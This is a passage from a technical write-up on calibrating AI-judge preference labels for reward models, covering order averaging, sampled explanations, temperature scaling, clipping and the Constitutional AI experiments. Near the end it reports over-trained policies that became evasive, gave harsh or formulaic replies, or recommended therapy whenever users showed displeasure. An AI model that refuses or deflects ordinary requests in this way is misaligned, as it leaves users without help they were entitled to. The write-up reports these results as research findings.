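Most of the conflict disappears when the formats are considered separately, because the 40 cases cover only the two scoring formats. When judges chose directly between two responses, as Lee and colleagues' judge did, explanations helped in Wang and colleagues' experiments too. The exception was GPT-4o on RewardBench, where accuracy rose from 88.6% to 90.5% without an explanation. Explanations helped small judges a lot. Without one, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 74.2% to 68.6% and its mean squared error rose from 0.187 to 0.214, so its labels became less extreme but also worse. GPT-4o always had its lowest mean squared error without an explanation.

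Lee and colleagues measured agreement only after rounding each label to 0 or 1, so their table cannot show whether explanations made the probabilities worse. For summaries, they also kept only the pairs on which human raters were very confident, which excluded most close pairs, where the label should be near 0.5. The gains in agreement were small, at most 1.4 percentage points. On harmlessness, the prompt with the highest agreement (72.1%) used two worked examples and no explanation.

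Lee and colleagues also trained policies using two sets of summary labels, one from the basic prompt and one from the detailed prompt with an explanation. The basic labels produced the more accurate reward model, 77.9% against 74.2% on held-out human preferences. But people preferred summaries from the detailed-prompt policy 59% of the time, or 55% after a correction for length. The prompts differed in their instructions as well as in the explanation, and Lee and colleagues warn that comparing two policies isn't enough for a general conclusion. Still, the result suggests that reward model accuracy alone may not be a sufficient basis for choosing a labelling method.

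On this evidence, a strong judge should answer without an explanation when the developer wants soft labels. A small judge should write an explanation before choosing between two responses, but Wang and colleagues recommend having it score each response separately, without an explanation. Their study used off-the-shelf judges from 2024 and did not train a policy on the labels.

### Asking in both orders

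Averaging over both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, matters most when the judge's two answers conflict. Suppose the judge gives a response a 0.98 probability of being better when it comes first and 0.30 when it comes second. The averaged label is (0.98 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.64, which lowers the target reward gap from 3.89, using the first order alone, to 0.58.

If we average the logits instead, 0.98 and 0.30 become 3.89 and −0.85, their average is 1.52, and the sigmoid of that is 0.82. This would be right if position added a constant to the judge's logit in one order and subtracted it in the other. But it gives more weight to whichever answer is more extreme, so an exaggerated 0.98 distorts the result more. Averaging probabilities is therefore safer with an overconfident judge.

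The judge's probabilities from the two response orders should be averaged before they are rounded to a verdict. Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, with a tie option, on RewardBench pairs. It was right on 57% of them when they took the most likely verdict in each order and then combined the two, and on 73% when they combined the probability distributions first. Two contradictory verdicts cancel to a tie, but the probabilities still show which was stronger.

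Averaging the judge's probabilities over both response orders softens a label only when the judge's answer depends on the order. If a response gets 0.999 in one position and 0.997 in the other, the average is 0.998. PaLM 2's largest version picked the same response in both orders on 82% of pairs, so averaging could leave most of its labels close to 0 or 1.

### Averaging several explanations

When a judge has to reason before answering, the developer can sample several explanations at a temperature above 0, read the probability of answer A after each, and average them. The average estimates P(A), the judge's overall probability of choosing A across all the explanations it might give. If the interface doesn't return probabilities, the developer can use the share of sampled verdicts that favor A instead.

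Lee and colleagues tried this on summaries, and agreement with human preferences fell:

| Explanations per order | Temperature | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 78.0% |
| 16 | 0.3 | 76.2% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 75.1% |
| 16 | 0.7 | 74.0% |
| 16 | 1.0 | 72.8% |

Using 4 explanations instead of 16 changed the results by at most 0.4 percentage points. Lee and colleagues suspect that a higher temperature produces worse explanations. In one of their examples, the judge at temperature 1.0 attributed a detail to the wrong summary and reversed its choice. Sixteen random explanations were worse than one greedy explanation, but they report no result for a single random explanation at, say, temperature 0.7, so averaging may still have improved on one. The experiment also measured only which response won, so the averaged labels could have been better calibrated even though they were less accurate.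 This is one experiment with a 2023 model, and it took 32 queries per pair.

Later work on other judging tasks is more favourable, within limits. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had judges check whether an AI agent's work met a list of criteria. Majority voting gave modest gains on research tasks and larger ones on coding, and the gains levelled off after three to five votes. Tian and colleagues found that sampling ten answers gave a lower ECE than stated confidence for DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller models trained on its output, but a higher ECE for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. A model that reasons first can reach different conclusions across samples, while GPT-4o gave nearly the same answer each time.

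Repeated sampling measures how consistently a judge answers, but a consistent judge can still be wrong. With enough samples, the average approaches the judge's P(A), which may be far from the chance that A is better. If flattery always misleads the judge, every explanation will favour the flattering response, and the label will give that response a probability close to 1. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls such mistakes self-consistent errors and defines them, for question answering, as wrong answers that a model repeats in all 15 random samples and in its greedy answer. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites evidence that methods that look for inconsistency do worse than chance at detecting these errors.

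A model's consistency is only weakly linked to its accuracy. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59 between a model's agreement with itself and its correctness. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the most consistent frontier model in the study agreed with itself at a rate of about 0.8 or more on 77% of its results, and 48% of those high-agreement results were wrong. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had two small judges rate each response three times. LLaMA-3-8B repeated its rating 97.3% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 92.3%, but LLaMA's ratings agreed less with human ratings than Qwen's did. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) found that a small classifier trained on a judge's internal representations was better calibrated than repeated sampling and needed at most a tenth of the computation.

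Counting votes also brings back hard labels, because ten votes out of ten for A give a label of exactly 1. A judge whose explanations favour A only 74% of the time would produce that result about once in twenty attempts. Averaging the probabilities after each explanation avoids an exact 1, but if all ten are 0.999, the average is still 0.999.

A developer may not need many samples per pair. The reward model's gradient, σ(Δ) − p, is linear in the label, so the label from one randomly sampled explanation gives the same gradient on average as the mean label from many. In the example with P(A) = 0.70, one sample gives a label of 0.999 on 70% of similar pairs and 0.001 on the rest, and a reward model that treats those pairs alike learns the right reward gap. Greedy decoding could give 0.999 on all of them. One sample is no longer enough if the reward model memorises individual pairs, and Lee and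 colleagues' results suggest that randomly sampled explanations can be less accurate.

### Changing the principle or the judge

Repeated samples from one judge share its systematic errors, so changing something that affects those errors may help more than sampling again. For example, a developer can ask the judge about the same pair of responses under different principles and average the answers. If the judge gives one response a 0.99 probability of being better under 12 of 16 principles and 0.01 under the other 4, the label is 0.745. *Constitutional AI* used 16 principles in this way. The averaged label reflects how much the verdict depends on the criterion, but averaging doesn't remove a bias that appears under every principle, such as a preference for long responses.

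Another option is to average over different models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement between models to choose among candidate solutions to problems with definite answers. This picked correct answers more often than agreement among one model's samples did, by up to 20 percentage points on competition mathematics. With judges, the benefit depends on how much their mistakes differ, and Hossain and colleagues' ten judges were equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones.

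A simple average also weights every judge's probabilities equally, regardless of how reliable they are. If one judge gives 0.999 and two give 0.4, the average is 0.60, which favors the response that only the most confident judge preferred. *Who can we trust?* (2026) fits an extra parameter for the reliability of each judge's probabilities while ranking the responses. It mentions calibrating each judge separately before averaging as an alternative.

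Tian and colleagues gave one language model the verdicts, confidence scores and explanations of several judges and asked it for a final decision. With Qwen3-235B in this role, accuracy on JudgeBench reached 86% and ECE fell to 6, compared with 80% and 11 for a majority vote. With GPT-4o, accuracy stayed at 50% and ECE was 44. DeepSeek-R1, answering ten times on its own, reached 85% with an ECE of 7, so a developer who has one strong reasoning judge may gain little from adding weaker ones.

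## Checking and correcting a judge's confidence near 0 and 1

Even after careful prompting and averaging, most of a judge's labels may lie above 0.99 or below 0.01. A developer has to compare the labels with human choices to find out whether this confidence is justified, and can then use the same choices to fit a correction.

### Checking the ends

The pairs for this check should come from the data that will train the reward model, so that they have the same kinds of prompts, responses from the same language model, and labels made in the same way, including any averaging over orders. A benchmark of deliberately difficult pairs would exaggerate how overconfident the judge is on ordinary pairs, while a set of easy pairs could miss overconfidence on hard ones. People choose the better response in each pair without seeing the judge's label. The developer then sorts the pairs into bins by confidence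 and compares the average confidence in each bin with the judge's accuracy there.

The bins should get narrower toward 1, because small changes in probability there produce large changes in the reward gap. Edges at 0.9, 0.95, 0.98, 0.99, 0.995, 0.998 and 0.999 are between 0.7 and 1 apart in log-odds. Suppose a judge states 0.92 on 500 pairs and 0.998 on another 500:

| Stated confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Target gap from the label | Gap that matches the accuracy |
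|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 480 of 500 | 0.960 | 2.44 | 3.18 |
| 0.998 | 479 of 500 | 0.958 | 6.21 | 3.13 |

With a single bin from 0.9 to 1, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.959, so the ECE is zero. The judge is underconfident at 0.92 and overconfident at 0.998, and the two errors cancel. Separate bins for the two confidence levels give an ECE of 0.04 and show that the judge is no more accurate at 0.998 than at 0.92.

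Even with narrow bins, the overall ECE can be misleadingly low, because it measures errors in probability while the reward model learns log-odds. A judge that always gives 0.999 and is right 97% of the time has an ECE of only 0.029, but its labels train the reward model toward a reward gap of 6.91 when the judge's accuracy supports 3.48. It is therefore better to compare log-odds in each bin, as in the last two columns of the table.

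### How many human labels the ends need

If a judge's true error rate is e, the chance of finding no errors in n pairs is (1 − e)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for e gives an upper bound of about 3/n, with 95% confidence. To support a label of 0.99, the error rate has to be at most 0.01, which takes about 300 pairs without a single error. A label of 0.999 takes about 3,000. A few errors raise these numbers quickly:

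| Errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Pairs needed to support 0.99 | Pairs needed to support 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 470 | 4,700 |
| 3 | 7.8 / n | 780 | 7,800 |

All of these pairs must come from the bin being checked. If only a fifth of the judge's labels are that extreme, a random sample would need to be five times as large. Selecting pairs by the judge's label requires a smaller sample, but the bins must then be reweighted when computing an overall figure.

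Showing that a judge is overconfident takes far fewer human labels than confirming that its confidence is accurate. If a judge assigns 0.999 confidence but is right 95% of the time, 100 pairs will contain about five errors. If the 0.999 were accurate, two or more errors would occur in only about one in 200 such samples. A developer with 100 human labels in the top confidence bin can therefore usually detect serious overconfidence, but can't confirm that the judge's labels are as accurate as its confidence implies.

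Human mistakes also limit what this check can show. If people accidentally pick the wrong response on 1% of pairs, a perfect judge would appear to make about 30 errors in 3,000 pairs, and collecting more of these labels could not confirm that a confidence of 0.999 is accurate.

### What counts as correct when people disagree

Suppose 80% of raters would prefer the first response in a pair. If one randomly chosen rater decides which response is correct, a judge that picks the first is right 80% of the time, so its confidence should be 0.80. If the majority of three raters decides, the judge is right 90% of the time, and with five raters 94%. With a very large panel, it is almost always right and its confidence should be close to 1. A confidence that changes with the size of the panel, even though the responses are the same, is a poor target for a reward model.

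The Bradley-Terry model describes the probability that a rater prefers a response, so the label should match the share of raters who prefer it. A single rater's choice works too, because on average it equals that share. Several votes per pair are still useful for checking individual labels, because they show whether a judge assigns 0.8 to pairs where raters split 80 to 20 or to a mixture of unanimous and evenly divided pairs.

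Correcting a model's probabilities with majority votes can make them worse. Tao, Luo and colleagues showed this in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026), using artificial points in three clusters. The outer clusters had certain labels, but in the middle cluster raters would choose one class 70% of the time and another 30%. They trained a small network on the majority labels, then fitted three standard corrections to majority labels on separate data.

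| Correction | ECE against majority labels | ECE against single raters' labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25% | 6.26% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.11% | 9.64% |
| Platt scaling | 0.68% | 9.70% |
| Histogram binning | 1.32% | 9.65% |

All three corrections improved calibration to the majority label but worsened calibration to the raters. Every example in the middle cluster had the same majority label, so the network was underconfident relative to those labels, and temperature scaling made its predictions more extreme. A developer who checked only against majority votes would have concluded that the corrections worked.

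Tao and colleagues fitted a temperature for an image classifier on photographs with many human labels each. Fitting to majority labels gave a temperature of 2.03, while fitting to the full set of votes gave 3.18. These temperatures would correct a preference label of 0.999 to 0.97 and 0.90, respectively. Fitting to one randomly drawn vote per example matched the results from the full set of votes on all four of their benchmarks. One vote on each of many pairs is therefore probably better for fitting a correction than many votes on a few pairs, provided nobody replaces the votes with majority labels.

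*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) compared temperatures fitted to rater shares with those fitted to hard labels in nine combinations of classifier and dataset, six of them on language. The rater-share temperatures were 1.26 to 3.48 times the hard-label ones, and the difference was much larger for language than for images. Part of the difference may come from the data and the fitting method. The hard-label temperatures were fitted on a separate validation set by minimising log loss, while the rater-share temperatures were fitted on half of the multi-rater test set by minimising the Brier score. The language examples in the multi-rater set were also unusually ambiguous, which would raise the fitted temperature anyway.

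The choice of reference can mislead. Fitting one of Dogah's language classifiers to rater shares improved its Brier score against those shares from 0.184 to 0.140, but raised its ECE against majority labels from 0.091 to 0.130. Neither study tested preference judges, but the same reasoning applies to them because people often disagree about preferences too.

### Corrections fitted to human choices

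Each common correction replaces the judge's label p with a function of p. The judge's log-odds are z = log(p / (1 − p)).

| Correction | Corrected label | Fitted parameters | Behaviour near 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(z / T) | T | Divides the log-odds by T at both ends |
| Platt scaling | σ(az + b) | a, b | Multiplies the log-odds by a and adds a constant |
| Beta calibration | σ(a log p − b log(1 − p) + c) | a, b, c | Multiplies the log-odds by about a near 0 and b near 1, and adds a constant |
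| Isotonic regression | Any non-decreasing step function of p | One value per step | Flat at both ends, sometimes at exactly 0 or 1 |

A developer fits temperature scaling, Platt scaling and beta calibration by minimising the log loss on human-labelled pairs, and isotonic regression by minimising the squared error. Temperature scaling leaves the label unchanged when T = 1, Platt scaling when a = 1 and b = 0, and beta calibration when a = b = 1 and c = 0.

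Temperature scaling can't set a ceiling on the labels. With T = 2, a label of 0.999 becomes 0.969, but one of 0.999999 becomes 0.999. This is a problem if the judge's accuracy stops improving above some level of confidence. Suppose a judge assigns 0.9 to half of its pairs and is right on 85% of them. It assigns 0.999 to the other half and is right on 95%. The best single temperature is about 1.85, which turns 0.9 into 0.77, which is too low, and 0.999 into 0.977, which is still too high. The target gap for the confident pairs falls from 6.91 to 3.73, but 95% accuracy corresponds to a gap of only 2.94.

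If a reward model matched every target gap exactly, temperature scaling would have the same effect as multiplying the KL coefficient β by T. The two methods differ when the reward model averages the labels of pairs it can't distinguish. Suppose a judge gives a response 0.999 in seven of ten such pairs and 0.001 in the other three. The average label is 0.70, so the target gap is 0.85. With T = 2, that gap falls to 0.79, while the gap for ten labels of 0.999 falls by half, from 6.91 to 3.45. Temperature scaling therefore mainly shrinks the gaps on which the judge is consistent, whereas raising β weakens the effect of every gap equally.

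The extra parameters of Platt scaling and beta calibration are rarely useful for preference labels. Which response comes first in a pair is arbitrary, so if swapping them changes the judge's label from p to 1 − p, it should also change the corrected label from q to 1 − q. This requires b = 0 in Platt scaling, and a = b and c = 0 in beta calibration, which reduces both to temperature scaling. A developer can enforce this by fitting on every human-labelled pair twice, once in each order. An offset far from zero before this step suggests either a position bias that averaging has not removed or a pattern in how the dataset lists its responses.

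Isotonic regression can represent a ceiling, because its steps can have any height as long as they never go down. It is best fitted to the judge's confidence and whether the judge was right, so that both orders of a pair get the same treatment. But the top step is unreliable. If no other pair in the sample shares the highest confidence and the judge got that pair right, the fitted value there is exactly 1, and the correction turns a saturated label into a hard one. For a judge that is right on 95% of its most confident pairs, this would happen in 95% of samples where only one pair has the highest confidence.

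Bunched scores make this worse. When hundreds of labels lie between 0.998 and 0.9999, differences in the fourth decimal place determine which step a pair falls on, and the position of the steps depends on chance. Histogram binning gives a more stable ceiling by replacing each confidence with the observed accuracy in its bin. In the example with two groups of 500 pairs, labels of 0.998 would become 0.958. Each bin needs enough pairs to estimate accuracy reasonably well. A bin without errors still gives a value of 1, so the upper bound of 3/n on the error rate is a safer guide there.

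### A correction that gained too much accuracy

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) compared these corrections on panels of judges. Li weighted each judge's vote by its accuracy on a calibration set and added the weighted votes as log-odds. The sum treats the judges as independent, so it quickly becomes extreme. If ten judges were each right 70% of the time and all agreed, the combined probability would be 0.9998, even if they shared most of their errors. On JudgeBench, the combined votes of 38 judges were right on 74% of pairs but had a log loss of 1.22, much worse than the 0.69 from always answering 0.5.

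The corrections seemed to work very well. On RewardBench 2, a harder version of RewardBench, temperature scaling left the panel's accuracy at 84.2%, but Platt scaling raised it to 98.8% and beta calibration to 100%. On JudgeBench, beta calibration raised the accuracy of a plain majority vote from 70.4% to 100%.

These gains are suspicious. A correction that preserves the order of the probabilities can change a verdict only by moving the threshold for choosing between the two responses. If the better response comes first in about half of the pairs, moving the threshold could produce 100% accuracy only if the first response's vote share were higher in every pair where it is better than in any pair where it is worse. That is hardly possible when the majority vote is wrong on 30% of pairs.

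The most likely explanation is that nearly all the pairs had the same outcome. If a 1 meant the judge had picked the correct response, the true answer would always be 1. A correction with an offset could learn this and output 1 for every pair, regardless of the judges' votes. Temperature scaling has no offset, which explains why it left the accuracy unchanged.

Other figures in the paper suggest the same thing. Isotonic regression had a log loss of 0.001 on all four benchmarks, which is the loss from giving the correct answer to every pair a probability of 0.999, the highest that Li allowed. The paper attributes this to overfitting, but the losses are supposed to come from pairs outside the calibration set, where a correction that had memorised its data would do badly. After beta calibration, all the predictions were above 0.8, although the raw ones had covered the whole range from 0 to 1.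 If the order of responses had been random, about half of the calibrated predictions should have been close to 0. This is still an inference from the published figures.

Another problem with the Platt scaling results is that log loss on JudgeBench is 0.012 in one comparison and 1.230 in another. In the second comparison, temperature scaling reached 0.547 with 150 labels. Platt scaling should have been able to do about as well, because it includes temperature scaling as a special case. Li also reports that beta calibration improves sharply once it has about 30 labels. With 20 labels, its losses are identical to those of temperature scaling on all four benchmarks, so the improvement may only reflect the software switching methods between 20 and 30 labels.

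The results for temperature scaling should still hold, because it treats a pair the same way whichever response counts as 1. It lowered the log loss from 1.22 to 0.55 on JudgeBench and from 0.41 to 0.23 on RewardBench. With only 20 labels, it still reached 0.57 on JudgeBench and 0.29 on RewardBench. It needs little data because it fits only one parameter, but 20 labels can't show whether the corrected labels near 1 are accurate.

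The paper mainly recommends keeping weak judges in a panel and calibrating the whole panel. In theory, an extra judge can't increase the loss if the developer knows exactly how to use its votes, and a judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time. But the experimental evidence comes from beta calibration (log loss on RewardBench 2 was 0.006 with all judges and 0.013 with the five most accurate), so the apparent label problem affects that evidence too. Anyone fitting these corrections can guard against the problem by entering each pair in both orders and checking that accuracy is the same before and after correction.

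### Fitting score differences to human votes

A judge that scores each response separately provides another starting point. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, used one for a method they call Soft-Elo. Their data came from LMArena, a website where people compare responses from two language models and vote for the better one. Eight judges each rated about 25,000 pairs. A judge gave both responses scores from 1 to 10 on six criteria, such as factuality and clarity, and the researchers averaged the differences over the criteria and both response orders. If s is the resulting difference, the label is

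p = σ(ks)

where k is a constant fitted to human votes by minimising the log loss. This is temperature scaling with the score difference in place of the judge's log-odds and k in place of 1/T.

Judges agreed with people more often when the score difference was larger. Among pairs where both had chosen a winner, they agreed on 53% when the difference was close to zero and 85% when it was above 4. Using the raw difference as the log-odds (k = 1) gave overconfident labels. For Qwen3-32B, fitting k gave a value of 0.50 and reduced the ECE from 0.14 to 0.03. With that k, a difference of 2 points gives a label of 0.73 and a difference of 4 gives 0.88.

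Unlike token probabilities, Soft-Elo labels have a built-in maximum. The scores run from 1 to 10, so two scores can differ by at most 9. The fitted values of k ranged from 0.36 to 0.60, so the highest possible label was between 0.96 and 0.995, depending on the judge.

Kargi and Salinas used the labels to rank language models. They fitted the Bradley-Terry model with one strength per language model, rather than one score per response as in a reward model, and compared the resulting Elo ratings with ratings based on human votes. With hard labels, the judges usually ranked the models correctly but spread their ratings too far apart, and the average error was 45.9 Elo points. Soft labels reduced the error to 17.9 points and hardly changed the order. A reward model also needs gaps of the right size, but each Elo rating averages over hundreds of pairs, so the experiment provides little evidence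 about the gap on any single pair.

Much of the improvement may not have depended on the score differences. When the researchers gave every winner the same label, 0.75, the average error was 17.5 points, compared with 17.8 for Soft-Elo in the same test. They picked 0.75 after seeing the errors, which gave it an advantage, and a constant of 0.95 did much worse, at 35.4. It makes sense that 0.75 did well, because the judges agreed with people on 72–78% of the pairs where both chose a winner. A constant label equal to the judge's accuracy is calibrated on average, even though it can't separate easy pairs from hard ones.

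The handling of ties has a large effect on the fit. People called about 40% of the comparisons ties, and Kargi and Salinas left these out when fitting k. Counting them as labels of 0.5 reduced k to about 56% of its value and raised the Elo error by about 7 points. It would also shrink a reward model's target gaps by the same factor. Excluding ties gives the probability that a person prefers the first response, given that they prefer one at all. This probability is too extreme for pairs that people would call ties, so if the reward model's training data contains many such pairs, it is more consistent to include ties in the fit.

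A single constant also can't fix scores that carry little information. On French-language comparisons, k fell to 0.13 and 0.14 for two Qwen judges because larger score differences barely predicted agreement with people. Soft labels still reduced both judges' rating errors, but largely by moving all the models' ratings closer together, and the rankings got worse. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation with human ratings fell from 0.81 to 0.58. That judge also reversed its preference on 47% of comparisons when the responses swapped positions. A very small k is a reason to replace the judge, and a developer can check for reversals without any human labels.

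For the other judges, a k fitted on the original data worked almost as well on the French data as one fitted to that data. But k fell by about a factor of ten when the researchers changed the scoring scale from 1–10 to 0–100, so a new prompt needs a new fit. Calibration also didn't predict which judge would produce the best ratings. Qwen3.5-27B had the worst ECE of the eight judges after fitting (0.10) but the smallest Elo error (13.6).

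The same method helps with panels of judges. Taking the most common verdict of the eight judges gave an Elo error of 56 points, worse than the average single judge with hard labels (48), because voting removes more of the uncertainty. Converting each judge's scores to calibrated probabilities and then averaging them gave an error of 16, compared with 18.5 for single judges with soft labels.

### Training the judge to state probabilities

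All these corrections take the judge's answers as given. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, instead trained two small judges, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to write down the probability that response B is better. They used reinforcement learning, with a reward based on a proper scoring rule. If p is the stated probability and y is 1 when the reference label favours B and 0 otherwise, the two rewards are

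Brier reward: 1 − (p − y)²

log reward: y log p′ + (1 − y) log(1 − p′)

Here p′ is p clipped to the range from 0.001 to 0.999, which keeps the log reward finite. An answer without a readable probability gets the lowest possible reward, which is 0 for the Brier reward and log 0.001 ≈ −6.91 for the log reward.

Both rewards favour honesty. If B is really better with probability q, the derivative of the expected Brier reward with respect to p is 2(q − p), so the judge does best by stating p = q. The same is true of the log reward within the clipped range. One label per pair is therefore enough, because a judge that sees many similar pairs earns most by stating the frequency among them. The two rewards differ in how they punish mistakes:

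| Stated probability of the chosen response | Brier reward if right | Brier reward if wrong | Log reward if right | Log reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.64 | −0.51 | −0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.02 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.00 | −6.91 |

When the judge is wrong, raising its confidence from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the Brier reward by only 0.02, but lowers the log reward by 2.30. The log reward therefore discourages false certainty more strongly. Its large penalties may also make training unstable, because a few confident mistakes can dominate an update.

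The training method, GRPO, limits this problem but doesn't remove it. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and standardises their rewards by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose four answers assign probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.999 to the wrong response. Their standardised rewards are 1.10, 0.55, −0.08 and −1.58 under the Brier reward, and 0.71, 0.59, 0.43 and −1.72 under the log reward. Under the log reward, the extreme answer accounts for most of the spread, so the judge gets little information about whether 0.6 was better than 0.8.

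Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model, produced the reference labels, answering each time as a different randomly chosen persona to imitate a varied population. Li and colleagues collected one vote on each of 50,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. For comparison, they fine-tuned the judges to reproduce vote shares on 5,000 prompts with ten votes each. The test set had 1,000 prompts with ten votes each, and agreement in the table means matching the majority of those votes.

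| Method | Gemma: agreement | Gemma: ECE | Gemma: Brier score | Qwen: agreement | Qwen: ECE | Qwen: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 80.7% | 0.129 | 0.142 | 73.8% | 0.210 | 0.213 |
| Share of 10 sampled answers | 78.5% | 0.140 | 0.155 | 70.9% | 0.217 | 0.231 |
| Share of 30 sampled answers | 79.2% | 0.137 | 0.151 | 72.5% | 0.208 | 0.221 |
| Temperature scaling | 80.7% | 0.083 | 0.122 | 74.0% | 0.153 | 0.165 |
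| Fine-tuning on vote shares | 83.1% | 0.097 | 0.126 | 82.6% | 0.134 | 0.139 |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 87.1% | 0.088 | 0.095 | 85.8% | 0.102 | 0.110 |
| Reinforcement learning, log reward | 85.5% | 0.114 | 0.117 | 82.4% | 0.147 | 0.147 |

Repeated sampling was a poor substitute for calibration. For both judges, confidence estimated from ten sampled answers had a higher ECE than the token probabilities, and tripling the number of samples hardly lowered it.

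For Gemma, temperature scaling had a slightly lower ECE than reinforcement learning with the Brier reward (0.083 against 0.088), even though it fits only one number. Reinforcement learning had a much better Brier score (0.095 against 0.122) because it also changed which responses the judge preferred, which temperature scaling can't do. (The 0.2-point rise in Qwen's agreement is two prompts out of 1,000 and may come from ties or rounding.) For Qwen, whose original choices were worse, reinforcement learning was better on both measures.

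The log reward did worse than the Brier reward on every measure for both judges. This is consistent with the concern about instability but doesn't prove it, since a reward can train a judge steadily and still produce worse probabilities. Li and colleagues also conclude that a labelling budget is better spent on many prompts with one vote each than on fewer prompts with ten votes each. Their comparison supports that conclusion only weakly, because it changes the training method along with the data.

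Since the votes came from Gemini, the table shows how well the judges learned to predict Gemini's votes, and any bias in those votes would count as correct. On another dataset, PandaLM, the trained Gemma judge agreed with human annotators on 73% of comparisons, more often than GPT-4 did, but this measures only its choices, not its probabilities. A developer who trains a judge this way still needs human votes to check its probabilities near 0 and 1, and may need to fit a separate temperature for it.

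## Clipping the labels

Clipping, also called clamping, limits how extreme a label can be. The developer chooses a range and moves every label outside it to the nearest edge:

clipped label = min(max(p, 1 − c), c)

Clipping limits each label to the range from 1 − c to c. The range is symmetric because the order of the two responses is arbitrary. With c = 0.8, a label of 0.999 becomes 0.8, one of 0.03 becomes 0.2, and one of 0.65 stays the same. Unlike temperature scaling, clipping caps the target reward gap at the logit of c.

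| Range | Largest target gap | Largest gradient at the start of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 0.3–0.7 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 0.2–0.8 | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 0.1–0.9 | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.05–0.95 | 2.94 | 0.45 |
| 0.01–0.99 | 4.60 | 0.49 |

The score gap on a pair can still exceed the ceiling, because updates on other pairs also change its scores. When it does, the gradient from the clipped label shrinks the gap, whereas the gradient from a hard label never shrinks a gap that favors the response labeled as better.

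A developer who shows the judge both responses in both orders should average the two answers before clipping them. If c = 0.6 and a response gets 0.98 in one position and 0.30 in the other, the average is 0.64, which clips to 0.6. Clipping first turns the answers into 0.6 and 0.4, which average to 0.5, a tie.

### The Constitutional AI experiment

The best-known use of clipped AI labels is in *Constitutional AI*. Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmlessness. They trained their reward model on 135,296 comparisons in which people chose the more helpful response and 182,831 in which an AI judge chose the less harmful one.

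For each harmlessness pair, Bai and colleagues drew one of their 16 principles at random and put it in the judge's question. Each label therefore reflected a single principle, and the averaging happened in the reward model, which learned from many similar pairs labelled under different principles. Suppose 12 of the 16 principles favour a gentle refusal over a blunt one, and the judge is certain every time. About three-quarters of such pairs then get a label near 1 and the rest get one near 0, so the target gap is logit(0.75) = 1.10. Bai and colleagues report that this made the reward model notably more robust than using a single principle, but they give no measurements. *AURORA* (2025), which used a judge to label the individual steps of solutions, similarly found that averaging the judge's answers over several prompts gave more accurate labels than a majority vote.

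Bai and colleagues used two kinds of judge. One was a pretrained language model that answered directly, and with it, soft labels led to much better results than hard ones. They suspect this is because the soft labels were already fairly well calibrated, and they show that the judge's probabilities roughly matched its accuracy on comparison questions they had written themselves. But each training pair was two samples from the same model, which may be harder to tell apart, so the labels used in training could have been less well calibrated.

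The other judge was a model trained on human helpfulness feedback, and it reasoned step by step before answering. Its reasoning usually included an explicit choice between the options, so the probabilities that followed were close to 0 or 1. Clipping them to 0.2–0.8 improved the results slightly, and clipping them to 0.4–0.6 improved them further. Without clipping, the policy learned to give more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues used 0.4–0.6 for their main results.

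They could have softened these labels by averaging over several explanations per pair. On their comparison questions, averaging over five made the judge slightly more accurate, but Lee and colleagues later found that averaging reduced agreement on summaries. Five explanations per pair would have required more than 900,000 explanations for the training data.

Bai and colleagues describe their comparisons of soft, hard and clipped labels as qualitative and report no scores for them. In crowdworker ratings of the final policies, the policy trained on clipped labels from the reasoning judge seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained on soft labels from the direct judge. Since the judge, the reasoning and the clipping all changed, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clipping.

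### Harsh and formulaic replies

Too much reinforcement learning made the policies in *Constitutional AI* worse. Some replies to harmful requests were overly harsh, and others contained boilerplate reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues list three changes that seemed to improve the responses: rewriting the principles to discourage over-reactive or accusatory replies, varying the principles, and using soft or clipped labels. They don't say how much each change helped, so we can't attribute all of the over-training to saturated labels.

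Similar replies appeared in an earlier Anthropic project that used only human preference labels. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes policies that recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. It attributes this to optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. The policy's scores on hostile prompts had reached the upper tail of those in the reward model's training data, while its scores on ordinary requests were still well within the usual range.

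A later experiment also suggests that the mix of data matters. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained three 175-billion-parameter policies from the same starting model on the same prompts. Each reward model used 97,706 AI-labelled comparisons. Two used general principles about doing what is best for humanity, and the third used the original principles with a reasoning judge.

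| Principles | AI labels | Human helpfulness comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for humanity | Soft | None | Evasive after about 250 training steps |
| Best for humanity | Hard | 97,706 | Not evasive |
| Original | Clipped to 0.4–0.6 | 97,706 | As helpful as the hard-label policy and slightly more harmless |

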